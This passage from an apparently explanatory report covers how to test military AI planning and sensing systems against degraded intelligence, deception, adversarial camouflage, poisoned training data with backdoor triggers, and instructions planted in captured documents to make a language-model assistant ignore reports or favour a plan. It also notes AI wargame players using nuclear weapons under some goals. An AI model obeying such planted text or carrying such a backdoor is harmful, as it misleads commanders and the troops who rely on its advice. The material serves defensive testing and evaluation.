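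Repetition in the source text could produce even the bend in the curve, without any breakdown in reasoning. Suppose each useful fact appears in two sentences, and the score is proportional to the share of facts that survive. If the testers remove 20 per cent of the sentences at random, each fact has a 4 per cent chance of losing both copies. If they remove 60 per cent, the chance is 36 per cent. The table compares Claude's scores with this calculation and with one in which both copies always disappear together.

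| Sentences removed | Claude Opus 4.6 | Copies lost independently | Copies lost together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 20% | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| 40% | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.34 |

The third column comes close to the real scores without assuming any change in how the model reasons. This is weak evidence, because other explanations could fit three points just as well and the researchers do not report how often their scenarios repeat a fact. Their published example does repeat some, such as a hospital courtyard that appears in the intelligence annex, a reference plan and the final question. The last column is a reason to doubt the good result at 20 per cent. An enemy that silences every source on one sector also removes the repeated copies of a fact, so the score may start to fall at once.

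The contradiction test is even harder to interpret. *WARBENCH* says in one place that the false reports replace true data and in another that they are added to it. If a false report replaced a fact that appeared only once, the scenario contained a false statement but no contradiction for the model to notice. When both versions remain and seem equally credible, picking one is usually a mistake, though sometimes a small one. In the brigade's case it loses 3.50 points, the same as following a drone whose reports are no better than coin flips. Better reasoning could recover those points, but not the information lost to the contradiction.

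The grading may also be biased, because the three judges, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, were among the models tested. If a judge gave its own plans an extra 0.09, its average score across the three judges would rise by 0.03. That could affect the ranking, since Claude scored 0.84, GPT-5.4 Pro 0.79, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was not a judge, 0.77. A constant bias would matter less for the shape of a curve, because it would raise every point equally.

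Li and colleagues checked the judges against human experts on 27 scenarios. With expert checklists, Claude and GPT-5.4 Pro each agreed with the experts in 25 cases and DeepSeek in 23. But they were judging whether a plan broke the laws of war, so their agreement only indirectly supports the tactical scores. The sample is also small, so 25 correct answers are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 77 to 98 per cent.

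Tactical errors can be hard to see in a fluent plan. The researchers manually examined a plan DeepSeek wrote for a scenario with complete information. The plan turned 250 ordinary infantrymen into 125 sniper teams and relied on the enemy fearing a helicopter attack during a dust storm that had grounded the helicopters. A judge using a checklist might give such a plan credit for allocating its troops and exploiting the weather.

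WARBENCH reports no human baseline. A staff that lost 60 per cent of its intelligence would also plan worse, and it is unclear whether it would score above or below 0.52. To find out, officers should plan from the same damaged texts within a realistic time limit, and other officers should grade all the plans without knowing who or what wrote them. The results show that these models' plans get much worse as information disappears or conflicts. They don't show how much of the decline comes from poor reasoning and how much from missing information, which a buyer would need to know before paying for a better model.

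Newer models may weigh evidence better, but in the experiments by Shao and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 weighed it reliably only when it had exact figures for how reports depended on one another. WARBENCH's scenarios give verbal descriptions, so a newer Claude might not avoid the fall. Changing WARBENCH would be as useful as rerunning it. A better version would remove whole sources as well as random sentences, keep both sides of every contradiction, give credit for justified requests for information, and repeat each run.

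### When the same question gets different answers

Repeating a test can reveal a fault that an average hides. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024), Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth asked five models to advise an American president during a fictional crisis with China over Taiwan. They ran 20 simulations for each model, each time collecting 20 answers to the same request and comparing all 190 pairs.

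The researchers scored each pair with software that compares the meanings of words in context. Identical texts score 0 and unrelated ones about 1. To calibrate the scale, they altered other texts by replacing words with synonyms, which produced an average score of 0.08, rearranging sentences (0.17), and changing the meaning (0.37). They took a score of 0.25 or more as a sign of a real difference in meaning. All five models gave inconsistent advice by this measure. GPT-4 was the least consistent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were the most.

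Some of this variation comes from a setting called temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. Setting it to zero removes most of the chance, but for most of the models, rewording the request without changing its meaning could alter the advice more than random sampling did. A staff officer's wording could then influence the plan as much as an intelligence report.

Different advice isn't always bad, because two different plans may be equally good. Nor does consistency show that advice is good, since a system could recommend the same bad plan every time. Some unpredictability helps against an enemy that learns, which is why the brigade's best strategy in the two-move game was to mix its attacks. But variation that depends on an officer's phrasing doesn't give the same protection, because that strategy set the odds of each attack deliberately.

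Testers should therefore measure how much the inconsistency worsens outcomes. Suppose a system without drone reports recommends holding in eight runs out of ten and attacking north in the other two. It changes its advice often, but its average avoidable loss is only 0.85 points. If those two runs had recommended a disastrous plan, the same rate of disagreement would be unacceptable.

All five models are now old, so their individual scores are out of date, but the method is still useful. A year later, according to *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, few benchmarks systematically assessed how models behave in military decisions. WARBENCH has since added degraded intelligence, but it reports no repeat runs, so it doesn't show whether models become less consistent as information disappears. A tester could find out by running each degraded scenario several times with several wordings.

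Inconsistency may also serve as a warning during operations. Shrivastava and colleagues cite research in which varied answers helped identify invented facts. A planning system could generate ten plans and alert the staff if they differ in important ways. This would probably work better for missing reports than for planted ones, because a convincing decoy gives every run the same false reason to defend the northern bridge, and all ten plans may agree.

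### Camouflage and decoys

An enemy can also target the AI itself. Researchers have designed patterns and signals that make a neural network misread an input, often without a person noticing anything wrong. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, RAND, 2022) investigated whether an enemy could use such methods to hide a valuable vehicle from cameras, radar and radio interception.

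In a laboratory test on small images, an attack cut a classifier's accuracy from 73 per cent to 8 per cent when the attacker had a complete copy of the model. An attacker with neither the training data nor the model's design still cut it to 18 per cent. Keeping the training data and design secret therefore gave little protection, though the attacker in this test could alter every point in an image.

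When the patterns were added digitally, three other models detected almost no vehicles. For a field trial, the researchers printed the patterns, attached them to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone. The printed patterns confused the software at low altitude but stopped working above about 100 feet, because the camera could no longer resolve their details. Zhang and colleagues estimate that patterns that defeat long-range surveillance might have to be the size of a football field.

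They also calculate that if an attack fooled the software in 99 per cent of video frames, the software would still identify the vehicle every 3.3 seconds. This assumes that errors in consecutive frames are independent, but those frames show almost the same scene. An attack that works on one frame will probably work on the next, so the vehicle could stay hidden for much longer.

Ordinary interference often reduced accuracy more than a specially computed attack did. Software that recognised speakers was right 82 per cent of the time on clean recordings. The attack reduced this to 70 per cent, added static to 56 per cent, and a lower-quality recording to 32 per cent. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the attack was built to fool transcription software, not software that recognises speakers. Still, a test programme with little money should start with noise, weak signals and poor recordings,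 because these also occur without an enemy.

In the radar simulations, bright reflections placed over vehicles cut a standard detection score from 57 to 32. After the researchers retrained the model with such reflections, it scored 56. Such retraining depends on someone discovering the attack. An attack that hides a vehicle leaves no obvious error on the screen, so the staff may not learn of it until the vehicle appears somewhere else.

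Using several sensors makes hiding harder, since a pattern painted to fool a camera has no effect on radar. But simple voting between sensors can fail, as Zhang and colleagues illustrate with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car had cameras, radar and a laser range-finder. In the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, its software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times. Each change erased her tracking history, so the software never had enough data to predict that she would cross the car's path. A military fusion system would make a similar mistake if it deleted the record of a column's movements whenever it changed the label from "trucks" to "tanks". Testers can check for this by making the label change repeatedly while the object stays on the same course.

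The RAND study excluded decoys and attacks delivered through computer networks, so its reassuring conclusion about hidden vehicles can't be extended to planted evidence that would mislead a planner. A decoy works if the software classifies it as real and the analyst believes it is, so it doesn't have to exploit any peculiarity of a neural network.

A good decoy test uses matched cases. In one, the vehicles near the northern bridge are real. In another, they are decoys that leave a clue, such as engines that never warm up. In a third, they are decoys with no clue that the sensors could detect. Testers should fault the system for missing the decoys only when the sensors could have detected a clue. They need the case with real vehicles because a system that flags every report as suspect would otherwise pass. They should also trace each error through to the final recommendation. If the system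 treats the vehicles in the north as uncertain and recommends keeping a reserve that can reach either bridge, its advice may be sound even if it never identifies the decoys.

### Poisoned training data and hidden instructions

An enemy can prepare some deceptions before the system enters service. In data poisoning, an attacker alters the examples a model learns from. Some poisoning makes the model worse in general, which a test on trusted data held out from training can reveal. A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until a particular signal, the trigger, appears in its input. The model then makes the error the attacker wanted.

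Testing every possible trigger for a backdoor is intractable, according to the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a study for the US Air Force. A high score on clean scenarios is no evidence against a backdoor, because attackers design backdoors to stay inactive in them. The study therefore puts more weight on controlling who can change the data and on software monitors that check the model while it runs. Test engineers can simulate a backdoor, force the model to fail and see whether the monitor reacts.

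A monitor for a planning system could catch a route through a minefield or a plan that needs more fuel than the brigade has. It would be less likely to catch a plan that favours the wrong bridge, since that plan breaks no rule. Testers should include this kind of failure too. They could also add a known, harmless contamination to a copy of the training data and see whether the developer's checks find it. If the checks miss it, they might also miss real contamination.

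Retraining gives the enemy another chance to mislead the system, because a system that learns from recent operations also learns from whatever the enemy chose to show it. An enemy could spend months teaching it that troop movements in the northern woods are harmless. The National Academies describe this as an inherent trade-off, because refusing to retrain leaves the system with outdated data. A developer can limit the risk by keeping the old version, running both versions on the frozen scenarios, and paying extra attention to cases where their advice differs. The test data also need protection, because an attacker who can remove scenarios from the test can hide a weakness without changing the model.

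Language-model assistants can also confuse the staff's instructions with the documents they analyse, because they receive both as text. A captured order or a web page might contain a sentence telling the model to ignore certain reports or favour a certain plan. An analyst who reads only the model's summary might never see that sentence. Checking the document's facts would not expose it either, because it need not contain any false intelligence.

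An evaluator can test whether a model obeys instructions planted in its intelligence by running each scenario twice, with and without a harmless instruction inside one document, such as a request to include a meaningless code word in the answer. If the code word appears, the model has followed the instruction. The evaluator should then check whether embedded text can change the recommendation, and repeat the test with different wordings and positions, since a filter may catch only the phrases its developer expected. A control document that legitimately quotes an order is also useful, because an intelligence system has to report the contents of an enemy order without carrying it out.

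Filters alone are a weak defence. Limiting what the assistant can do is safer, because a document that misleads it then cannot also make it send messages, delete reports or change a source's reliability rating. Separate software can check that each claim in a recommendation refers to a real report. The National Academies recommend applying the Pentagon's "zero trust" strategy, under which every user, device and program must continuously prove its identity, to all of the Air Force's AI systems. This would make it harder to slip a document into the system, but a genuine scout may still hand in a genuine enemy document containing planted text.

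### Red teams in realistic conditions

There is fairly broad agreement that ordinary computer intrusion deserves attention first. The National Academies consider it the most likely route to an AI component, and *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) argues that attacks on the surrounding computers are often more practical than mathematical attacks on the model, provided the attacker can get in. For example, an intruder might edit the map directly instead of trying to deceive a camera. The National Academies also warn that an attack developed on an accessible model may work on a protected one, so keeping the model secret is only a partial defence, and that defences built for known attacks are not effective against new ones. Training KataGo against one ring attack, for instance, left it open to others.

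DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) program worked on general defences and tools for evaluating them. A later program, SABER, tests under conditions closer to those of the battlefield. The program's description, DARPA's *SABER*, states that researchers have not practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, and that the security risks of battlefield AI therefore remain largely unknown. This is more cautious than RAND's conclusion that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk than academic research implies. RAND's trial is good evidence about printed patterns seen from a distance, but it covered too few models and attacks to establish how much risk such attacks pose in general.

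DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes a 24-month plan for SABER in which red teams attack existing AI-enabled ground and air vehicles in a series of exercises. Program manager Nathaniel Bastian says researchers haven't fully explored how an enemy could combine different attacks to cause real harm. The exercises could provide some evidence about this, but they leave out the newest planning tools. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) excludes language models and limits the program to discriminative AI, which detects and classifies things. The program does allow attacks on the computers that run the model.

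Testers of a planning assistant could still copy the approach by giving a red team the access that a real enemy might have, letting it combine jamming, decoys and planted documents, and scoring the recommendation that the commander receives. A test that scored only the camera's labels would count every misidentified tank as a failure, even when the fusion software corrected it. It would also count a single wrong label as a minor error, even if it sent the whole brigade to the wrong bridge.

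## Searching for the scenarios and opponents that defeat the system

In a degradation test, people choose the scenarios and then damage the inputs, so the test can't expose a weakness that appears only in a battle nobody thought to include. To find such battles, testers use scenario search, in which software explores many scenarios to find those where the system does worst. They also use live opponents who can try whatever they like.

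### A search through 20,000 small battles

*Adversarial Experimentation in Atlatl* (2025), a thesis from the US Naval Postgraduate School, reports a search of this kind. Atlatl is a computer wargame that Chris Darken wrote at the same school. Red and Blue take turns moving infantry, armour and artillery over a grid of hexagons, and combat involves no chance. As *Mastering the Digital Art of War* (2024) explains, two programs can play each other without a display or a human player, so a computer can play thousands of games. It still can't try everything, because one Atlatl scenario has about a billion distinct states, according to *Zero-sum turn games using Q-learning* (2025).

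The thesis tested three programs. NAMaiV5 and NAMaiV9 follow scripts, while Pascal is a neural network trained on the test scenario. Each scenario produced two scores, one from a match in which the program under test played Blue against a Red program, and one from a match in which the Red program played both sides. The difference between the scores helps to separate a poor decision from a hard scenario. For example, if Blue starts badly outnumbered, the tested program might lose by 40 points and still do better than the Red program, which loses by 45 from the same position. But the Red program falls short of the best possible play, so the comparison would miss a mistake that both programs make.

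The search began with Latin hypercube sampling, a way of spreading a limited number of scenarios evenly over the range of every factor. Suppose testers can afford four scenarios and want to vary three factors. They divide each factor's range into four equal parts and use each part exactly once:

| Scenario | Enemy companies | Visibility (km) | Length (turns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3–4 | 0–1 | 15–19 |
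| 2 | 7–8 | 2–3 | 5–9 |
| 3 | 1–2 | 3–4 | 20–24 |
| 4 | 5–6 | 1–2 | 10–14 |

The computer then picks a random value within each part. Four scenarios chosen purely at random would cover all four parts of any given factor only about 9 per cent of the time. A complete grid would cover every combination of parts, but it would need 64 scenarios for these three factors and more than a million for ten.

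Using only four scenarios saves effort but leaves some combinations untested, including the strongest enemy with the worst visibility. The thesis used 20,000 scenarios, which is far better, but with ten factors at three levels each, that would still leave at least 66 per cent of the combinations untried.

The thesis then used Sobol indices to find the factors that mattered most. A Sobol index is the share of the variation in scores that a factor explains. In an invented test, a planner earns these scores:

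| | Clear weather | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Weak enemy | 80 | 80 |
| Strong enemy | 60 | 20 |

If all four cases are equally common, the mean is 60 and the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is 600. The planner averages 80 against a weak enemy and 40 against a strong one, and the variance of those two averages is 400. Enemy strength alone therefore explains two-thirds of the variation. The averages for clear weather and fog are 70 and 50, with a variance of 100, so fog alone explains one-sixth. The last sixth comes from the two factors together, because fog does no harm unless the enemy is strong. For a score Y and a factor Xᵢ, the index is

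Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

where E[Y | Xᵢ] is the average score at each setting of the factor. Testers can also calculate a total index, which adds all the combinations that involve the factor. Fog's total index is one-third, twice its share on its own.

A Sobol index depends on how often each condition appears in the sample. If fog occurs in only 1 per cent of the scenarios, its total index falls to about 7 per cent, but a strong enemy in fog still cuts the score to 20. Sobol indices are therefore useful for deciding where to search first, but a low index is a poor reason to drop a rare condition from the test.

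Neighbourhood search looks for the worst case by starting from one scenario, trying small changes one at a time, keeping the most damaging one, and repeating. Suppose the planner scores 80 in clear weather against a weak enemy. Adding fog leaves the score at 80, while strengthening the enemy lowers it to 60, so the search keeps the stronger enemy. Adding fog then lowers the score to 20.

Like the step-by-step search for the most damaging missing reports, this method can miss changes that do harm only in combination. Repeating the search from many different starting scenarios makes this less likely, and a Latin hypercube sample is a convenient way to choose them.

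In the thesis, neighbourhood search found scenarios that cut performance by up to 65 per cent. That was the largest drop among three simple programs on one small scenario, so it is a poor guide to how much a full planning system's performance would drop. Neighbourhood search was more efficient than differential evolution, a common alternative, and found more damaging scenarios. Differential evolution keeps a population of scenarios and creates new ones by adding part of the difference between two of them to a third. For example, if two scenarios have ten and six enemy tanks and a third has seven, it might add half the difference to the third and try nine.

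The scripted programs did worst when the forces were unequal or the opponent changed, while Pascal was more sensitive to the length of the scenario and to unfamiliar clusters of terrain. Changes to terrain near the centre of the map had particularly consistent effects on behaviour. The programs probably failed differently because the scripts contain their programmers' assumptions about the enemy, while Pascal had learned one battlefield and one length of game. If so, the scripted programs need new rules for fighting when outnumbered, and Pascal needs more varied training. Pascal is only one neural network, so its results don't establish that learned planners generally fail this way.

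Learned programs can also have trouble with familiar opponents. *Zero-sum turn games using Q-learning* describes an Atlatl policy meant to protect against 16 known scripted opponents. The policy came with an estimate of the score it could secure, but its Red side scored less than that against some of the 16. The researchers attribute this partly to training that concentrated on those opponents and explored too little elsewhere. Their check would suit other systems because it needs no outside standard. A score below the system's own estimate shows that either the system or the estimate is wrong.

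### Judging how hard a search has looked

A search that finds no way to defeat a system may have been too short. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026), a simulation study of economic planning, describes an adversarial search for conditions in which the best-performing planner would lose. The search found none, but it took only 18 steps through a ten-dimensional space and ran each set of conditions once. The paper calls this search shallow and recommends combining several search methods and restarting each.

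One way to judge whether a search has run long enough is to plot the worst result found against the number of attempts. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (2026) includes curves based on the number of enemy replies. Its test holds one friendly plan fixed in each of 50 scenarios and generates the replies in several ways. If a plan's worst score falls from 60 after 10 replies to 45 after 100 and 38 after 1,000, a longer search would probably find something worse still. If the score is still 38 after 10,000, that search method is probably close to the worst case it can find, though a different method might find a worse one.

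When chance affects the simulated battle, a search for low scores finds unlucky runs as well as hard scenarios. Suppose 1,000 scenarios all have a true average score of 70, and single-run scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points. If each scenario is run once, the lowest score would typically be about 38, even though all the scenarios are equally hard. Testers should rerun the lowest-scoring scenarios with fresh random numbers before they report a weakness.

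### What a clean result proves

Suppose a system passes 300 scenarios drawn at random. If its true failure rate were 1 per cent, the chance of 300 passes in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. After n tests without a failure, the upper bound is the value of p that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

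and is close to 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 clean tests.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. The 50 scenarios in *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* come from five templates, such as maritime interdiction and humanitarian evacuation, each combined with ten random seeds. Fifty independent passes would put the failure rate below about 6 per cent. But if a planner's success depended only on the template, the test would contain only five independent cases, and passing all five would only put the failure rate below about 45 per cent.

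Atlatl's settings make it easy to overcount in this way. The user can generate a fixed number of scenarios and cycle through them, which helps in repeating an experiment. With five scenarios, however, two deterministic programs would play the same five games 60 times each in a run of 300. Another setting creates a new scenario for every game and is the one to use for estimating a failure rate.

Even with independent tests, the bound applies only to the distribution the testers drew their scenarios from, and an enemy has no reason to keep to that distribution. If there are 10,000 equally likely scenarios, a failure rate just under 1 per cent could still leave 99 that defeat the system. A random opponent would seldom reach one of them, but a capable enemy may need to find only one, much as the adversary in the Go studies repeatedly steered KataGo into the same kind of position.

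*Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) distinguishes between generating scenarios to expose failures and generating them to estimate performance without bias. The results of a search can't be used as an estimate, because the software chose the later scenarios based on where the system was doing badly. If 40 of the last 50 scenarios in a search are failures, that doesn't mean the system would fail 80 per cent of the time in ordinary use.

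Testers can examine rare conditions closely and still get an unbiased estimate if they choose the proportions in advance. Suppose they expect a deception in 1 per cent of battles but include one in 500 of their 1,000 tests. The system fails 200 of the 500 tests with a deception and 5 of the 500 without. The raw failure rate is 20.5 per cent, but weighting each group by its expected frequency gives

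0.01 × 40% + 0.99 × 1% ≈ 1.4%

This figure holds only if deceptions are rare, and the enemy decides how often to use them. If the enemy learned that deceptions worked and used them every time, the failure rate would be 40 per cent. A test report should give the rates for both groups as well as the weighted average.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

Search software can combine only the moves its designers gave it. A human opponent can suggest others, if the people running the exercise allow them.

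In 2002 US Joint Forces Command ran Millennium Challenge, an exercise that cost about $250 million and used live troops and computer simulation to test new ways of fighting. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy force. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so American sensors could not intercept them, then struck first with cruise missiles and swarms of small boats. In the simulation, the attack sank 16 American ships, including an aircraft carrier.

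The controllers refloated the fleet and continued the exercise. They later ordered Van Riper's side to switch on air-defence radars, which made them easy targets, and barred it from shooting down aircraft bringing in troops. Van Riper gave up his command in protest, and the American side won. The command's own report later acknowledged that the restrictions had left the outcome scripted.

Refloating the fleet made sense because thousands of troops were taking part, and stopping after the first attack would have left most of the planned experiments undone. But the later victory was not evidence that the new methods could beat an enemy free to resist them. The loss of the fleet was the most informative result because it came from a move the American side had not prepared for.

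A test of a decision-support system will face the same pressure, since an early defeat can waste an expensive exercise. The controllers can restart the exercise if they record the defeat as a result and treat what follows as a separate trial. They should also log every restriction on the enemy, the reason for it, and who imposed it. Someone who doesn't depend on the system's success should control the enemy's moves. The developer is the worst choice, and a program office that has promised a delivery date is only slightly better.

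### RAID's live opponents

DARPA's RAID experiments are a better model for testing prediction software against people. In one type of mission, Blue had to protect four buildings. Ownby and Kott report that the Red players sometimes attacked all four and sometimes concentrated on one or two, and that Blue occasionally gave up one building to defend the others better.

The organisers took several steps to keep the comparison fair. They didn't tell the Red players whether Blue had RAID or a human staff, and the players said in interviews afterwards that they couldn't tell. The two games of each pair took place several days apart, with RAID sometimes first and sometimes second. The organisers also discarded a few pairs in which something had compromised the comparison. Even so, RAID's 3.2-point lead in the second experiment reached a statistical significance of only 81 per cent. If RAID and the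 staff had been equally good, chance alone would have given RAID a lead that large about one time in five.

The Red players were not told when they were fighting software, so they could not look for mistakes that only software makes. A wartime enemy would probably know that such a system was in use and would study it. Testers should therefore run blind games to compare the system with a human staff, then open games in which Red knows about the system, can practise against a copy and earns credit for each new way to mislead the system.

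*Approaches to Validation of Information Fusion Systems* (Kott and Milks, 2016) describes RAID games with much poorer intelligence. Blue began with accurate positions for about 20 per cent of Red's forces, then received partial and sometimes inaccurate observations during the battle. Red hid its fighters, set ambushes and used civilian spies.

Kott and Milks object to grading fusion software by the distance between its map and the truth, because that distance also depends on how good the sensors and the enemy's deceptions are. They compare the software's error with that of an accepted standard, in this case the human staff. If S is the true situation, S′ the software's estimate and S″ the staff's, the software passes when

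P(|S − S′| < |S − S″|) > θ

where θ is the required probability. Suppose a clumsy Red causes errors of 50 metres for the software and 80 for the staff, while a cunning Red causes errors of 250 and 280. The software's error is five times as large in the second case, but it beats the staff by 30 metres in both.

The method assumes that a deception affects the software and the staff to a similar degree. A decoy that fools an image classifier but not an experienced sergeant violates this assumption, and an enemy would look for such decoys.

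The staff may also be a low standard under surprise. Kott, Buchler and Schaefer (2015), in *Kinetic and Cyber*, attribute the staff's larger errors mainly to cognitive biases. The staff often settled on a pattern they had learned earlier and discounted evidence against it, which led to gross errors when a clever Red changed its tactics quickly. A tool that beats such a staff may be useful to a commander who has no better alternative, but it could still be far from the best estimate the data allow. Testers should report avoidable loss alongside the comparison. The evidence from RAID would also be stronger if it came from outsiders, since Kott worked on the program and co-wrote all three of these accounts.

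Testing against live opponents takes a lot of time and people. Each RAID experiment consisted of 20 to 30 games over two weeks, plus about two more weeks for installation, testing and training. Each game required at least 20 people, including five or six Red players, Blue's commander, staff and operators, the controllers and the data collectors. Thirty games without a failure would only show that the failure rate was below about 10 per cent. Human opponents are therefore more useful for discovering new kinds of failure than for estimating how often failures occur.

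### Enemies played by AI

A language model can play the enemy for a small fraction of what human players cost. Bob Chalmers (2025) of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which does research for the US military, imagines an AI wargaming thousands of variations of a plan instead of a few.

In November 2025, George Mason University's National Security Institute tested an AI as the enemy in a crisis game. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes how 15 defence attachés and other military representatives from 12 NATO countries faced a Russia played by ChatGPT 4.0, already an old model by then. The crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard under naval escort. The prompt gave weights to Russia's priorities and institutions and penalised moves that risked retaliation. The model had to make a single national decision each turn. A gamemaster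 checked its moves only for obvious errors and did not rewrite them.

The model was good at creating difficult choices for the alliance. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model responded with armed coastguard vessels, a protest at the UN Security Council, a ban on Arctic crude exports, staged video of the boarding and deniable underwater operations. This split the attachés. Some wanted to press on, while others worried about losing the public argument. The model also kept its pressure below the level of open war, which the attachés and four outside experts on Russia recognised as typical Russian behaviour.

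It was much worse at surprising its opponent. The model raised the pressure in measured steps almost regardless of what NATO did. It never made a direct nuclear threat or reacted out of proportion, and the experts found it more logical and restrained than the Kremlin. Wolfe attributes this partly to the penalty for escalation and partly to the training text, which favours rational, consensus answers. The prompt adjusted the weights in response to events, for example adding 0.1 to the defence ministry's weight after a NATO attack, but such small changes made no real difference to the model's behaviour.

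The model also got facts wrong. It justified a "Scientific Safety Zone" with a maritime safety convention that doesn't provide for such zones, and it offered Poland better terms on liquefied gas that Russia doesn't sell there. Its operations ran without the delays, corruption and poor communication that hamper real ones. Some moves seemed to have no purpose, such as a proposal for an Arctic environmental conference under the UN.

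The steady escalation is probably the most serious of these faults for a tester. A fact-checker can catch an imaginary gas contract, but a decision-support system could learn to handle gradual pressure, pass every game against an opponent that escalates steadily, and then fail when a real enemy struck suddenly. Wolfe suggests giving the opponent a clear strategic objective from the start and making its behaviour shift more after specific events, such as a humiliation. Both changes seem worthwhile, but the game had no human Red team for comparison, so it can't show whether people would have been less predictable.

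Expert approval is also an awkward standard for a simulated enemy that is supposed to surprise. MacArthur's staff would probably have rated a simulation as unrealistic if it had China entering the Korean War. Testers should use experts to reject impossible moves, but keep moves that are merely out of character for the enemy.

Running the same model many times doesn't fix its biases. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, point out that AI players can complete hundreds of games in hours, while human players might manage dozens over months. But every copy of a model shares the same tendencies, so a thousand games can measure those tendencies precisely without showing whether a real enemy has them. In their Napoleonic games, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier. The model was apparently repeating history instead of responding to the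 game. Testing a planner against that opponent would overstate how well it could predict a France that did respond.

The way testers state the enemy's goals may matter as much as the choice of model. League and Dawson ran a crisis between two nuclear powers, and the AI players avoided war when they set their own agendas, even after one side received tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. Each version had only a few runs, and League and Dawson say they can't separate the effect of the goals from other features of the game. Even so, testing with only one set of enemy goals would be unwise. Testers should also use models from several developers and keep a fixed copy of each where they can, because a vendor's update during a test would change the opponent.

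### Combining the opponents

| Enemy | Cost | Repeatability | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted | Very low | Exact | None beyond the script |
| Found by search | Low per game, but may need thousands of games | Exact, if testers save the scenario and its random numbers | New combinations of moves already in the simulator |
| Played by a language model | Low | Partial, because answers vary and vendors update models | Can suggest unlisted moves, but leans towards familiar behaviour |
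| Human | High | Poor, because players learn and tire | Highest, if the controllers allow it |

These opponents are most useful in combination. Suppose a human Red commander starts sending orders by courier, and the system misreads the radio silence as a sign that no attack is coming. The developers then add couriers to the simulator, and a search varies their number, their speed and the length of the silence to find the cases where the system's advice is worst. A few of those cases become scripted tests that every later version must pass. Language models can propose more variations, such as fake radio traffic from an empty headquarters, for people to screen and add.

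Human players should return after each major change to the system, and preferably some of them should be new. Otherwise the developers may fix only the weaknesses that one group of retired officers likes to exploit and mistake that for general robustness.

### When the simulator is wrong

Most of these tests depend on a simulator to decide who wins. Errors in the simulator can hide a real weakness or make a good system appear to fail.

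Searches are especially likely to produce false failures because they select for whatever lowers the system's score, including simulator errors. Suppose the simulator lets enemy tanks cross a marsh in which real tanks would sink. A search may soon find that an attack through the marsh beats every plan. If the system truly fails in 50 of 10,000 possible scenarios and simulator errors make it appear to fail in another 100, random testing will rarely turn up either kind. A search that found all 150 would give the developers a list that was two-thirds wrong. If they retrained the system on that list, it might learn to guard the marsh with troops it needed at the bridges.

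Before dismissing an embarrassing defeat as a simulator error, testers should trace how it happened and identify the rule or number it depends on. In the case of the marsh, a soil survey could show whether the simulator is right. If a failure depends on an uncertain number, testers can vary that number along with the other factors. A plan that fails when an enemy missile hits 70 per cent of the time but succeeds at 65 per cent may not be a bad plan, because nobody is likely to know the hit rate that precisely.

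False confidence is harder to notice because there is no strange result to investigate. If the simulator has no couriers, a search can't find an attack that depends on them, and a human player can't carry one out. Even RAID's free players had limits of this kind. They could move their teams anywhere, but the simulator fired weapons automatically whenever it calculated that a team had a clear line of sight, and it determined casualties from probability tables. RAID's developers had used the same simulator to study how both sides fought, so any error in those tables could have affected both the tool and its test.

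Some simulators are biased against surprise. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* includes a combat check based on Lanchester's equations, which estimate each side's losses from the other side's size and effectiveness. The check adjusts a side's combat power according to how closely its plan follows doctrine. A simulator like this would have counted the German departure from accepted practice in France in 1940 as a weakness. The paper describes the check as deliberately limited, and its result should not settle whether an unorthodox attack would succeed.

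Atlatl removes chance from combat, so the same attack on the same position always has the same result. A plan that barely works will therefore work every time, even though it might fail almost half the time in a real battle. Testers can look for such plans by making small changes to the strength of each unit and checking whether the result reverses.

*Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) warns that a system may perform differently in the field than in a controlled or simplified test. It recommends combining evidence from models and tests with different levels of realism. For a planning system, testers might run 20,000 scenarios in a fast simulator, replay 200 of them in a slower, more detailed simulator built by a different team, and try two or three with real vehicles and sensors.

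The 200 replays should include some scenarios that the system passed. If testers replay only the failures, they can find scenarios that the fast simulator wrongly marked as failures, but they will miss any that it wrongly marked as passes. For example, if the system passes 19,000 scenarios in the fast simulator, testers could replay 100 of them at random in the detailed one. If the system fails 5 of those, about 950 of the 19,000 would probably also fail in the detailed simulator, although a sample this small is compatible with about 300 to 2,100.

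## How a system's successes and failures shape operators' trust

Operators come across a system's failures by chance in daily use, rather than looking for them deliberately as testers do, so the few they see may not be the ones that matter most. This experience shapes the habits that determine whether operators will follow the system's advice when it is wrong, or when it is right about something they did not expect.

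### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that a system will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, such as moving a battalion because the system recommended it. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, which for a planning aid means how well it performs under stated conditions.

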